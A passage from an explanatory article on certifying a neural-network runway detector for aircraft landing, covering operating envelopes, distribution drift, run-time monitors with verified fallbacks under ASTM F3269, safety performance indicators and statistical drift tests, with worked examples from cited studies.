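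The new method did much better than a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses all the data. When the researchers removed one region from the vertical data and treated it as forbidden, the hull admitted 54.7% of the test points there. The new method admitted 4.2%, or 0.55% once it had examples of forbidden conditions. It did less well in a sparse artificial test with five parameters, the same number as in the runway table. At a fixed threshold, the derived and true regions overlapped by at most 3% under the default rule for the width of the bells, and by up to 59% under another rule.

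These tests favour a problem with few dimensions. A collision-avoidance state is a short list of numbers, whereas the landing aid receives a 512-by-512-pixel image in three colours, or 786,432 numbers, and someone still has to choose the parameters that describe it. The derived envelope also shows where aircraft have flown, not where the system is safe. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the envelope includes any unsafe conditions in the records, and that they did not test the method under a shift between development and operation.

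Such a shift could easily go unnoticed. The method merges repeated occurrences of a condition before drawing the envelope, so a condition that occurred once affects the shape as much as one that occurred ten thousand times. Frequencies matter only when engineers set the threshold. The promised limit on wrongly excluded records holds only while future records resemble the ones held back.

### Drift with every input inside

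An envelope drawn by experts has the same limitation, because its ranges specify which conditions are allowed and not how often each occurs. The winter timetable's extra low-sun approaches could therefore raise the average error without breaching any limit. Take a better detector than the one in that example, with an error rate of 0.1% in clear daylight and 2% in low sun, and suppose that both conditions are inside the envelope. If 95% of approaches are in clear daylight and 5% in low sun, the average error is

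0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2% = 0.195%.

If the mix changes to 70% and 30%, it becomes

0.70 × 0.1% + 0.30 × 2% = 0.67%.

The average has more than tripled. A fleet that makes 200,000 approaches a year would go from 390 errors to 1,340, even though every approach is inside the envelope both before and after the change. A run-time monitor that checked the ranges would not reject any of these approaches.

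EASA's definition of the ODD nominally covers this, since it includes the "range and distribution" of the parameters. An applicant who took it literally would record the 95/5 mix as well as the limits on sun elevation. But the definition of the OD doesn't mention distributions, and neither does the suggested expert review. A distribution is also awkward to use as an operating limit. A limit on the share of low-sun approaches applies across many approaches, so a pilot can't check it on a single approach the way they can check whether visibility is below 5 km.

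A pilot landing in low sun faces the same 2% error rate as before. But aviation's numerical safety targets are averages per flight hour over all aircraft of a type, and a safety case that relied on an average error rate of 0.195% would now understate it by a factor of 3.4.

### Requirements for each condition and limits on the mix

One remedy is to set a separate error limit for each condition. If the error is below 0.3% in every condition, the average stays below 0.3% however the mix of conditions changes. The detector would have met a 0.3% limit on its original average, but its error in low sun is far above that. Its engineers would have to improve it in low sun or exclude low sun from the envelope.

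This protection takes a lot of data. Showing an error rate below 0.3% with 99% confidence takes about 1,530 error-free trials. Doing so separately in each of the 408 boxes takes about 625,000 trials, and being 99% confident about all the boxes at once takes about 1.4 million. Engineers would need even larger samples that allow for a few errors, because a detector with a true error rate of 0.2%, which meets the requirement, would complete 1,530 trials without an error only about 5% of the time.

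Rare conditions require the most recording. If low sun occurs on 5% of flights, collecting 1,530 low-sun approaches from ordinary traffic means recording about 30,600 approaches. Test pilots can schedule flights at dawn, but they can't control whether there is also haze. EASA would ideally like test data to come from real operation, with synthetic data added where appropriate.

Engineers need less data if they use fewer, larger boxes. Two conditions, clear daylight and low sun, would need only about 3,060 error-free trials in total. But the average error within a large box can drift just as the overall average did.

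The alternative is to limit the mix of conditions. With the error rates above and a share s of approaches in low sun, the average error in percent is 0.1 + 1.9s, which stays below 0.3% as long as s is below about 10.5%. Aviation has a precedent in helicopter parts, whose retirement lives assume a certain mix of manoeuvres, so heavier use can mean earlier replacement.

A limit on the mix is easy to write, but it has to specify whose approaches count and over what period. A fleet could stay at 10% while one owner who commutes at dawn makes 60% of his landings in low sun, with an average error of 1.24%. The limit also relies on accurate error rates for each condition, so it still requires testing, though it can tolerate a condition in which the detector is weak. The most practical arrangement for the landing aid may be to publish the error rate for a few broad conditions and let each operator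 work out the average for its own flights, which would have warned the dawn commuter.

### Conditions that nobody named

All of these remedies assume that the envelope has the right parameters. The runway table includes the sun's elevation but not its direction. Suppose that the 2% error in low sun is itself an average, of 0.5% when the sun is behind the aircraft or to the side and 8% when it is straight ahead, and that it is ahead on a fifth of low-sun approaches:

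0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 8% = 2%.

If the aircraft move to an airport whose runway faces the evening sun, and the share of low-sun approaches with the sun ahead rises to four fifths, the error in low sun becomes 6.5%. The sun's elevation, the visibility and even the share of approaches flown in low sun may be the same as before, so neither the ranges nor a limit on the mix would reveal the change.

EASA calls an input a "novelty" if it lies inside the ODD as written but would have fallen outside if engineers had described the ODD with at least one more parameter. An approach straight into the sun would be a novelty if the detector can't handle it. An outlier is outside the range of a parameter already on the list, so a simple range check can catch it. Deriving the envelope from data doesn't help with novelties, because that method also starts from a list of measured parameters.

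Engineers can easily overlook a parameter when they list operating conditions. Before the simulator experiments on LARD 2.0, few would have included rendering style.

Engineers may find a missing parameter by checking where the errors occur. If the detector makes most of its low-sun errors at three airports, they can ask what those airports have in common. Adding the sun's direction to the table, with four divisions, would raise the number of boxes from 408 to 1,632. Since direction matters mainly when the sun is low, engineers could divide only the 102 low-sun boxes, for a total of 714.

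They would also have to sort the existing images by the new parameter. The sun's direction is easy to work out if someone kept the time, place and heading for each image. To find the images where a wet runway reflects the light, they would have to look at every image unless someone had recorded the state of the surface.

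## Checking each input and falling back

A neural network computes an output for any picture of the right size. If a stone chips the landing aid's lens, the runway detector may still return four corners with a high confidence score. A run-time monitor checks each picture, or the output computed from it, and blocks the output if the check fails. The model stays frozen, and engineers normally freeze the monitor's rules before approval too.

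### Conditions, pictures and outputs

An envelope monitor compares the current conditions with the stated operating envelope. The landing aid could calculate the sun's elevation from the date, time and position, and use satellite navigation to find its distance from the runway. Rules like these are simple enough to verify by ordinary methods, but they only work for conditions the aircraft can measure, and a small aircraft probably has no sensor that detects a wet runway.

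An out-of-distribution detector compares each input image with the training images and flags it if it differs too much. Someone has to set the threshold, since ordinary images also differ from one another.

An output check examines the model's result. Suppose an aircraft approaches a runway at 36 metres per second with a camera that takes ten pictures a second. At 2,000 metres from the runway, it moves 3.6 metres between pictures, so the runway should look about 0.2% wider in each new picture. If the detected runway is 10% wider in one picture than in the previous one, at least one of the two results is wrong. This check can't reveal an error that stays the same from picture to picture.

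*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) checks the shape of the runway instead. A network estimates the position of each runway corner and the uncertainty of that estimate. Conventional software then uses the runway's known dimensions to find the camera position and orientation that best fit all the estimated corners, and measures the remaining mismatch. The method comes from satellite navigation, where receivers detect a faulty satellite because its signal is inconsistent with the others.

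Four corners have eight coordinates, and the camera's position and orientation account for six unknowns, which leaves two numbers for checking. Let s be the sum of the squared mismatches, each measured in units of its predicted uncertainty. If the uncertainties are accurate and the errors follow a bell curve, then for a good picture

P(s > c) = exp(−c/2).

A limit of c = 9.2 would therefore reject 1% of good pictures. But if glare moves all four corners in the same direction, they may still fit a runway seen from a slightly different angle, and the check would accept the wrong result. Valentin and colleagues warn that the predicted uncertainties are only reliable on data the network handles well. On unfamiliar pictures, the network can predict low uncertainty and still be badly wrong, which is why they added the shape check.

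Many detectors use values computed inside the network, between the input picture and the output. Hodge and colleagues distinguish detectors built into the model from separate ones wrapped around it. Built-in detectors need little extra computing but depend on the model's own workings. Hodge and colleagues also ask for measurable requirements, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a stated detection rate, because a requirement for "a robust detector" can't be tested.

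### From a picture to an alarm

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built an out-of-distribution detector for runway pictures that is simple enough to follow by hand. It works as follows:

1. For every training image, software computes four numbers: brightness, saturation (how strong the colours are), entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of sharp edges.
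2. For each of the four, engineers fit a smooth curve, called a beta distribution, to the values from all the training images.
3. They choose a small fraction, such as 1%, and find the cut-offs beyond which the curve says that values are rarer than this.
4. In flight, the software computes the same four numbers for each new picture and flags the picture if any of them lies beyond its cut-offs.

The same rule can be written as a score. For each of the four properties, the detector finds the share of the fitted curve that lies at least as far out as the new value, and the smallest share is the score. If a picture of a snow-covered airfield is brighter than 99.9% of the curve for brightness and its other properties are ordinary, its score is 0.1%. This is below the 1% threshold, so the detector flags the picture.

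If engineers cut off 1% at each end of each curve, the detector flags at most 8% of pictures that resemble the training images, because four properties can each exclude 2%. In the main test by Dario and colleagues, it flagged 19%. The test pictures showed runways absent from the training set, and some came from outside the envelope, so a higher rate is not surprising. The difference means engineers can't infer a detector's false-alarm rate from the threshold they chose.

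The four numbers describe the picture's general appearance, not its content. A closed runway marked with crosses could have the same brightness and saturation as an open one. The detector also checks each property separately, so it would miss an odd combination of ordinary values, such as strong colours in a dark picture. More elaborate detectors can recognise such combinations, but what they have learned is harder to verify.

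### Three monitors on the same runway pictures

The 2026 study aimed mainly to compare the kinds of monitor on one task. Dario and colleagues started from the LARD training images, removed the roughly one third that fell outside their envelope, and trained a small YOLOv5 runway detector on 6,410 pictures of 22 runways. They tested it on 2,212 synthetic pictures of 79 other runways. They counted a result as wrong if the network missed the runway, reported a false one, or drew a box that overlapped the true one by less than 70%. By this strict measure, the network was wrong on about 20% of the pictures.

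The envelope monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against a cone of permitted approaches, for example no more than 4° to either side of the runway. It could not check the weather because the dataset has no weather data. The second monitor was the four-number detector.

The third monitor checks the network's internal values. The researchers collected the last layer's values for detections that had been correct in training, sorted them into groups and drew a box around each group. In operation, the monitor rejects a detection whose values fall outside all of the boxes.

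The table gives the share of all pictures that each arrangement rejected, and two rates calculated from the published results.

| Monitors in use | Pictures rejected | Rejected pictures the network had got wrong | Error rate on accepted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 20.2% |
| Envelope | 20.5% | 22% | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 19.1% | 21% | 19.9% |
| Internal values | 10.6% | 38% | 18.1% |
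| Envelope and internal values | 27.7% | 27% | 17.6% |
| All three | 40.8% | 24% | 17.7% |

Together the three monitors caught about half of the errors, and Dario and colleagues emphasise that each caught some that the others missed. But they also rejected 39% of the pictures the network had handled correctly. If a monitor rejected pictures at random, the network would have been wrong on about 20% of them, and for the out-of-distribution detector the figure was only 21%. A pilot who saw guidance only for accepted pictures would still get a wrong result 17.7% of the time.

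The envelope monitor rejected pictures from outside the permitted cone, although the network happened to be right on most of them. These rejections make the monitor's record look worse than it is, because nobody had set out to show that the network would be right outside the cone, and an authority would want those pictures rejected anyway.

The out-of-distribution detector looked more useful in a second test, when the researchers added blur, fog, noise or extra brightness to the same pictures. With medium blur, the network's error rate rose to 42%, and the detector rejected every picture. Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of pictures, and the monitor of internal values caught only 6% of those errors, possibly because the noise had disturbed the values it relied on.

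With a medium amount of "frosted" blur, which imitates frosted glass, the network was wrong on 39% of pictures, and even the four-number detector caught only about a sixth of those errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors still reject too much for safety-critical use. Their network was small and had a high error rate, so a better detector and better monitors could well give better figures. However, a more accurate network makes fewer errors, which makes the false alarms harder to deal with.

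### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one picture in 1,000 is unsuitable for the model, and a monitor flags 95% of unsuitable pictures and 5% of suitable ones. Among 100,000 pictures, the monitor correctly flags 95 of the 100 unsuitable ones and wrongly flags 4,995 of the 99,900 suitable ones. About 98% of its 5,090 alarms are therefore false.

The same arithmetic applies to a medical alarm when a disease becomes rare. Raising the detection rate to 100% would hardly help, since it would add only five correct alarms. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall more than 50-fold, from 5% to about 0.095%.

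With the earlier camera and speed, an approach from 6,000 to 280 metres takes about 159 seconds and gives roughly 1,590 pictures, so a false-alarm rate of 5% means about 80 false alarms per approach. Waiting for several alarms in a row before acting may help little, because successive pictures are nearly identical and a monitor that wrongly flags one will probably flag the next. If errors in successive pictures were independent, three false alarms in a row would occur about once in five approaches. If the monitor instead flags either all of an approach or none of it, waiting for three alarms changes nothing, and 5% of approaches lose their guidance.

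False alarms matter less when the fallback is almost as safe as the model. Let h be the harm from using the model on an unsuitable picture, assuming it always fails there, and f the harm from one use of the fallback. The monitor reduces total harm if

0.00095 × (h − f) > 0.04995 × f,

which requires h to be more than about 54 times f. For an advisory display in clear weather, f is probably tiny, since the pilot can look out of the window. If every alarm made an airliner abandon its landing and climb away, the extra manoeuvres would bring risks of their own, and a monitor with this false-alarm rate could do more harm than good.

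### A simpler function that takes over

Blocking an output is enough only if the aircraft can do without it for a while. Otherwise, something has to take the model's place. Run-time assurance is a design in which a monitor watches a complicated function and hands control to a simpler, verified one when the complicated function misbehaves. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues' *ASTM F3269* traces the idea to the "Simplex architecture", proposed for control systems in 1998. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) aims to keep any unexpected behavior remaining in the learned component from affecting the system's safety.

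The main aviation standard for this design is ASTM F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It is intended mostly for uncrewed aircraft, though parts may apply to crewed ones. The standard surrounds a function that engineers cannot fully assure, called the "complex function", with four assured parts. An input manager checks incoming data, a safety monitor looks for misbehaviour, a switch selects which function is in control, and a recovery function keeps the aircraft safe.

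The complex function can be a human pilot instead of a neural network, as in the standard's example, a system that the US Air Force has fitted to its F-16 fighters. The monitor lets the pilot fly until a collision with the ground is imminent. An autopilot then pulls the aircraft up and returns control to the pilot once the terrain is clear.

The design uses two limits, and the outer one marks the edge of safe behaviour. The monitor switches control to the recovery function at the inner limit, so that the function has room to correct the aircraft. The aircraft may then return to normal, and the complex function may resume. The aircraft may also stay between the two limits, safe but still under the recovery function. If it crosses the outer limit, the design has failed.

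This means the other parts must be assured instead of the model. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, they need the same assurance level that the complex function would have needed. If a failure of the runway detector could be catastrophic, its monitor, switch and fallback must all meet level A. The fallback can perform less well, for instance by flying a less efficient path, but it must be safe wherever the complex function operates.

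The switch also needs evidence that it works, because a fault in it could leave the wrong function in control. ASTM requires designers to prevent harmful jolts when control passes between functions, and advises them to avoid "chattering", or rapid switching back and forth. It also tells them to set an acceptable false-alarm rate and not to use a monitor as an excuse for a poorly designed model.

A system is covered only in conditions where both a monitor and a fallback work. Suppose a landing system's monitors work beyond 280 metres from the runway, but engineers have verified its fallback, a climb, only beyond 800 metres. The system is covered only beyond 800 metres, and ASTM forbids its use any closer. To allow closer use, the designers would have to verify the climb at shorter distances or find another fallback.

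This approach may let developers update the complex function after approval with less new evidence, because the safety argument rests on the other parts. ASTM lists this among the benefits. The approach would work best with monitors that don't depend on the model, since engineers would have to rebuild a monitor of the network's internal values for each new version. Authorities may also give less credit than developers hope, because EASA refuses to lower assurance levels inside an AI component.

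### The runway-centreline tracker

Researchers have tried the idea on an uncrewed aircraft that taxis itself along a runway. A camera on the wing films the centreline, a neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading error, and a conventional controller then steers. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) describes the danger that hidden markings or a faulty controller could take the aircraft too far to one side, and eventually off the runway.

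Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, built a monitor for such a tracker in a flight simulator. The aircraft had to stay within 2 metres of the centreline. The monitor is a probability model that uses the picture, the network's estimates and the aircraft's recent movement to calculate the probability that the true distance exceeds 2 metres. If that probability reaches 30%, the monitor treats the limit as broken. The result becomes a command to stop, slow down or continue.

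The monitor was most valuable in conditions the network had not been trained for. Asaadi and colleagues tested a network trained only in clear weather on an overcast day at 12:15 pm. When the aircraft was beyond the 2-metre limit, the monitor detected this in 99% of cases and the network's own estimate in 1%. But when the aircraft was within the limit, the monitor wrongly reported a violation in 20% of cases, while the network's estimate never did. In three other conditions, with a different network, the monitor made no recorded errors. All the tests were in simulation, and the researchers describe their validation as not exhaustive.

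The monitor also forecasts the aircraft's position up to 2 seconds ahead, in six steps of 0.33 seconds. The researchers chose 2 seconds because the aircraft would take about that long to leave the runway after crossing the 2-metre limit. An aircraft taxiing at 25 knots (12.9 metres per second), the speed in the 2024 paper, and braking at 2 metres per second squared on a wet runway would need about 41 metres to stop. It would cover only about 26 metres in 2 seconds, so if it started to brake at the limit and didn't steer back, it would leave the runway before it stopped.

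A forecast that gave 2 seconds' warning would add 26 metres. After the 41 metres for braking, about 10 metres would remain, or 0.8 seconds, in which to process the picture, raise the alarm and apply the brakes. The system could wait for a second alarm 0.33 seconds after the first, but hardly for a fourth. With a picture every 0.33 seconds, false alarms in 20% of pictures would come every 1.7 seconds on average, so the designers would want the system to wait longer before braking than the remaining distance allows.

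*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2023), a study led from NASA's Ames Research Center, added a second network. With simulated dirt on the camera lens, the first network worked very well overall but failed when the dirt covered certain parts of the picture. The second was worse overall but less sensitive to dirt. The monitor switches to the second network when dirt appears in a critical place, and to a conventional fallback if neither network is good enough.

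To prevent rapid switching, one of He and Schumann's rules requires the picture to have been poor for at least 10 seconds and the second network to have been inactive for the past 20. A 10-second delay is reasonable for fog that thickens over minutes, but it would be useless for stopping an aircraft that is veering off the runway, because at 25 knots the aircraft covers about 129 metres in that time. Their paper shows how such a system could work, but it reports no detection or false-alarm rates, so readers can't judge how reliable the system is.

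### Unfamiliar inputs, familiar errors and ageing monitors

Critics of out-of-distribution detectors point out that an unfamiliar picture is not necessarily difficult. In tests by Dario and colleagues, the runway network was still right on 68% of pictures with the mildest noise, but the detector rejected nearly all of them. The researchers reply that such disturbances are rare, so rejecting them does little harm. This is a fair answer for a faulty sensor but a weaker one under drift, because a rare condition can become common. If the aircraft moves to a foggier region, a detector trained in clear air could switch the landing aid off for much of the winter, including on approaches the network would have handled well.

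The network can also be wrong on familiar pictures. It was wrong on 19.5% of the pictures that passed both the envelope monitor and the out-of-distribution detector, barely fewer than the 20.2% without any monitor. No check on a single picture can reveal that a difficult but permitted condition, such as low sun, has become more common, because detecting that requires statistics over many flights.

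Output checks can catch some of these errors, but they also depend on assumptions that can become outdated. The shape check uses the runway's recorded dimensions. If an airport shortens the runway and nobody updates the record, the check will reject correct corners. If new rules change which stripe counts as the start of the landing area, a detector that still marks the old stripe will produce wrong corners that still form a plausible runway.

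Learned monitors are especially likely to drift along with the model, since they rely on the same camera and often the same training data. Haze on the lens weakens colours and edges, so the four-number detector would gradually flag more pictures, whether or not the network still handled them correctly. A new camera that sharpened its pictures could instead bring some hazy ones back within the cut-offs. Faults in the training data also affect learned detectors. Hodge and colleagues describe a comparison of 20 detection methods in which wrong labels clearly reduced performance.

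Learned monitors are still useful, but engineers have to treat them as part of the certified baseline and retest them when the camera changes. They also have reason to base at least one monitor on something other than a model trained on camera images. For example, the formula for the sun's elevation doesn't go out of date, and haze on the lens doesn't affect a satellite receiver.

### When there is no safe fallback

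The usual argument for a fallback is strongest for a taxiing aircraft, because it can stop. A car can stop almost anywhere too, but stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous. An aircraft in flight can't stop, and the landing aid's fallback is a pilot who can see the runway. On a future airliner whose only pilot is already overloaded, a system meant to prevent an emergency may cause one if it switches itself off in the last minute before landing.

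Providing a fallback is also harder for vision tasks because, as Dario and colleagues note, there is often no straightforward alternative to a neural network. If conventional software could find runways reliably enough to take over at any moment, developers would have less reason to use a network. But the fallback needn't do the same job as the network. A verified climb to a safe height doesn't require finding the runway, and it only has to keep the aircraft safe until a pilot or another system can land it.

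In medicine, the fallback is usually a clinician working without the model. If a monitor blocks a sepsis score because the patient's data look unusual, the screen has to show that no score is available. Otherwise, a nurse may take the absence of an alarm to mean that the patient is at low risk.

Some functions have no adequate fallback in part of the operating envelope. Under the ASTM standard, designers must then either exclude those conditions from use or show that the model itself is reliable enough in them, which requires all the testing that the monitor was supposed to make unnecessary.

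## Watching for drift across many uses

Some changes can't be seen in any single picture, so someone has to collect results from many flights, or from many patients in a hospital, and compare them with the assumptions in the safety case. The model stays frozen during this work, most of which can happen on the ground, days or weeks after the flight.

### From an assumption to an indicator

UL 4600, the standard for autonomous products, organises this work around safety performance indicators (SPIs). An SPI is a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the quantity crosses the threshold, engineers treat the claim as false. *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics (Metrics Episode 14)* (2020) explains that SPIs also test whether safeguards reduce risk as much as engineers expected and whether fault responses work.

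A register of assumptions for the landing aid could look like this, with invented thresholds:

| Assumption | Measured quantity and threshold | Owner | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 10% of approaches are in low sun | Share of low-sun approaches among the last 200; alarm above 8% | Aircraft operator | Limit use at dawn and dusk |
| The lens is as clear as it was in the tests | Sharpness of each aircraft's pictures; alarm at 10% below the value at installation | Maintenance workshop | Clean or replace the lens |
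| The recorded runway dimensions are correct | Share of approaches to each airport that fail the shape check; alarm above 3% | Manufacturer's data team | Block guidance at that airport until someone checks the record |
| The detector errs on fewer than 0.3% of approaches | Errors in a random sample of labelled approaches; alarm if the sample no longer supports 0.3% | Manufacturer's safety team | Restrict use and investigate |

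Setting the first alarm below the limit leaves time to respond. If the true share of low-sun approaches is 5%, about 2% of batches of 200 will set it off by chance. If the share has reached 10%, about 80% of batches will.

All four are leading indicators, so they can give a warning before anyone is hurt. A count of accidents would be a lagging indicator. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, note that UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone. The standard also requires engineers to record which version of the system each measurement came from.

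An indicator can stay within its threshold while the claim it belongs to is false. For example, if more low-sun approaches face straight into the sun, errors increase but the share of low-sun approaches doesn't change. Ratiu and colleagues suggest watching for this with "meta-SPIs", indicators about the indicators. One counts losses that occurred without any lower-level SPI crossing its threshold. Each such loss suggests that the register lacks an assumption or has a threshold set wrongly.

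Another weakness is that an SPI gives only a pass or a fail. *CUBICS* (2026) notes that run-time monitoring typically reports whether a constraint is violated, but not how confident anyone can be about the probability of failure. A detector passes whether it makes no errors in 50 labelled approaches or in 50,000, but at 95% confidence the first result only shows an error rate below 5.8%, while the second shows one below 0.006%. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) adds that SPIs give no direct credit for a long record of good performance, and proposes a rule that would let confidence in a claim rise as well as fall. For the landing aid, recording the confidence bound next to each pass would be simpler.

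### Comparing new inputs with old ones

Operators can check most assumptions about inputs without knowing whether the model was right. A two-sample test compares a set of old inputs with a set of new ones and estimates how often a difference at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance if both sets came from the same distribution. At the 5% significance level, the test raises an alarm when that would happen less than one time in 20.

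The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test does this for one number at a time, such as the sun's elevation. Let F(x) be the share of approaches with the sun at or below elevation x. The test statistic is the largest gap between the old and new curves:

D = max over x of |F_new(x) − F_old(x)|.

If the share of approaches with the sun below 15° rises from 5% to 30%, D is about 0.25 or more. With 500 approaches in each sample, the test raises an alarm when D exceeds 0.086, so it would almost certainly detect this change.

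DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, part of the documentation for a data-checking software library, explains that the test is more sensitive to changes in the middle of a distribution than in its tails. The Anderson-Darling test gives more weight to the tails, so it is better at detecting, for example, an increase in extreme weather. But it may also react to differences in the tails that don't affect the model.

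Tests on one number at a time miss changes in how numbers combine, such as when steep approaches and low sun start to occur together. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole inputs instead. It needs a similarity score k for any two pictures, which is 1 if they are identical and falls towards 0 as they differ more. Usually the software compares values computed inside a network, because a comparison of raw pixels would mostly reflect small movements of the camera. Then

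MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new).

If pairs of old pictures have an average similarity of 0.6, pairs of new pictures also average 0.6, and pairs of one old and one new picture average 0.5, then MMD² is 0.2. It would be zero if all three averages were equal. To test whether 0.2 is unusually large, the software mixes all the pictures, splits them into two groups at random many times, and counts how often a split gives a value at least as large.

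MMD can in principle detect any change in the distribution of the values it compares, but engineers have to choose how quickly similarity falls with distance, and a poor choice can hide a real change. The number of comparisons also grows with the square of the sample size, from about two million for 1,000 old and 1,000 new pictures to about 200 million for ten times as many. DataEval also offers a method that trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. An AUROC near 0.5 means the classifier can't tell them apart.

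Input tests are attractive because changes in conditions are often much easier to detect than the errors they cause. Take the earlier detector whose average error rises from 0.195% to 0.67% as low sun goes from 5% to 30% of approaches. An operator who logs the sun's elevation needs only about 14 approaches to have an 80% chance of noticing. One who counts errors needs about 1,000 labelled approaches. (Both figures assume independent approaches, and 14 flights on one winter morning wouldn't qualify.)

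### Drift that does no harm

A test on inputs detects differences whether or not they matter. With 100,000 approaches in each sample, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test raises an alarm when D exceeds only 0.006. Sun elevation at a busy fleet's airports will vary by more than that from year to year, so a large operator could get an alarm every time it ran the test.

One remedy is to limit the test's sensitivity. DataEval caps the effective sample size in one of its tests at 75, so that the test reacts only to changes of about 0.2 standard deviations or more. This prevents alarms over tiny changes, but a tiny change in the average could reflect a large change in a rare and dangerous condition.

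For known conditions, it is better to convert the drift into a predicted error rate. If the share of low-sun approaches rises from 5% to 6%, the landing aid's predicted error rate rises from 0.195% to 0.214%, and nobody needs to act unless that is close to the limit. The error rate within each condition may also change, so someone still has to check it occasionally with labelled cases.

### Checking after every flight

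An operator who runs a test with a 5% false alarm rate every week for a year has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm, if the tests are independent and nothing has changed. A stricter threshold for each test would help, but the operator would have to know in advance how many tests there will be. Sequential tests avoid this requirement by limiting the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period.

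Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, built a sequential test that uses old pictures held back from training. After each new flight or taxi run, software pairs one picture from it with one of the old pictures, and a small neural network guesses which is newer. If the distribution hasn't changed, the guess is right half the time, however good the network is.

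The test score starts at 1. A correct guess multiplies it by 1.46 and a wrong one by 0.54. These two factors average 1, so the score has no tendency to grow without drift. If an alarm is set to go off when the score reaches 100, the chance of ever getting a false alarm is at most 1%, by a theorem about such sequences. This holds no matter how often or how long the operator checks.

Luo and colleagues tried the test on an aircraft taxiing along a runway in a flight simulator. They used 1,000 simulated runs, with morning and afternoon pictures as the old data and evening pictures arriving in order. Over 100 trials, the alarm came after 14.45 runs on average. This is close to the fastest possible, because even a perfect guesser needs 13 correct guesses in a row to reach 100. An earlier sequential method took 161 runs on average and missed the change in 34 trials. An improved version took 37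 runs on average and missed the change in one trial. In 300 trials without drift, the new test gave two false alarms.

The guarantee covers only false alarms. With the factors Luo and colleagues chose, the score grows in the long run only if the network guesses right more than 62% of the time. At 70%, the score would take roughly 60 flights to reach 100. At 60%, it would tend to shrink even though the inputs had changed. The network's guesses may improve as it trains on new pictures, but there is no guarantee of how soon.

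The test also uses only one picture per run, because pictures from the same run are too similar to count as separate evidence. The test is therefore unsuitable for stopping an aircraft in trouble, and Luo and colleagues intend it for decisions about later flights. In a trial with a small robot that imitates a docking spacecraft, they covered a little more of the docking target after each attempt. The alarm came at attempt 21, and the robot first failed at attempt 30.

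Luo and colleagues argue that operators should heed any alarm, since so few are false. But an alarm counts as false only if nothing has changed, so a true alarm can still be harmless. In the taxiing experiments, they had already confirmed that the changes made the aircraft run off the runway. A fleet whose old pictures all came from summer would get a true alarm every autumn, and someone would have to find out whether the change matters. The test is also a learning system, which is acceptable as long as it only sends reports to engineers and does not affect the certified model.

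### What the model's outputs can reveal

Tests on outputs are unaffected by changes that don't alter the model's answers. A simple test tracks how often a medical alarm sounds. In the earlier example, a fall in prevalence from 10% to 2% lowered the alarm rate from 18% to 11.6%. With only about 200 patients, a hospital would have an 80% chance of noticing the drop, even without knowing their diagnoses. The hospital would still have to find the cause, since healthier patients, a faulty blood-pressure monitor or a change in the disease could all lower the alarm rate.

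Another output test tracks the model's uncertainty, usually as entropy. For outputs with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on,

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

A model that assigns probabilities of 99% and 1% to two possible answers has an entropy of 0.06, and one that assigns 60% and 40% has an entropy of 0.67. If average entropy rises, more of the cases are ambiguous to the model. DataEval notes that this test would not detect a change in lighting that didn't make the model less certain. It would also miss cases that the model gets wrong with high confidence.

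None of these tests can detect concept shift when the inputs stay the same, however large the sample, because a frozen network's confidence scores and internal values then stay the same too. Fresh labels can show the change, but only if the labelers apply the new rules.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 papers and industry publications, explains that operators still use input and output tests because the correct answers are often unavailable in operation. They use drift as a stand-in for performance.

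### How many labelled cases it takes

Labelled cases measure the error directly, whatever kind of drift caused it. The difficulty is how many of them it takes. Suppose the old error rate p₀ is known, and the operator wants to detect a rise to p₁ with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of success. The usual approximation is

n ≈ {[1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))] / (p₁ − p₀)}².

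For a doubling of the error rate from 1% to 2%, this gives about 800 cases. The operator would expect 8 errors at the old rate and 16 at the new one. Errors come in whole numbers, so the real test is slightly less powerful. An alarm set at 14 or more errors would go off about 3% of the time if the rate had not changed, and about 73% of the time if it had doubled.

When errors are rare, the formula for a doubling simplifies to about 8/p₀. A doubling from 1 to 2 in 100,000 therefore takes about 800,000 labelled cases. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each make 200 approaches a year would need four years, with a label for every approach. (The earlier figure of 235,000 approaches before and after a change, for a doubling from 1 in 10,000, was higher than this rule suggests because the old rate had to be measured too, and the test looked for changes in both directions.)

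Larger changes take far fewer cases to detect. A tenfold rise from 1 in 100,000 takes only about 30,000, since two errors would be enough for an alarm. An operator with a modest fleet can therefore detect a sharp drop in performance but not a slow decline.

A common way to reduce the number of labelled approaches needed is to count less serious, more frequent errors. If the detector places a corner more than three pixels off on 1% of approaches, 800 labelled approaches are enough to detect a doubling of those small errors. This helps only if small and dangerous errors increase together. Haze on the lens might well increase both, but the detector could also mistake a closed runway for an open one while placing its corners perfectly.

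Software can produce some of the landing aid's labels, so people don't have to mark every picture. If an aircraft records its position accurately by satellite, software can calculate after the flight where the runway should have appeared in each picture. This calculation requires runway corners surveyed more accurately than those in the worldwide database that Bougacha and colleagues checked.

### Labels that are late or missing

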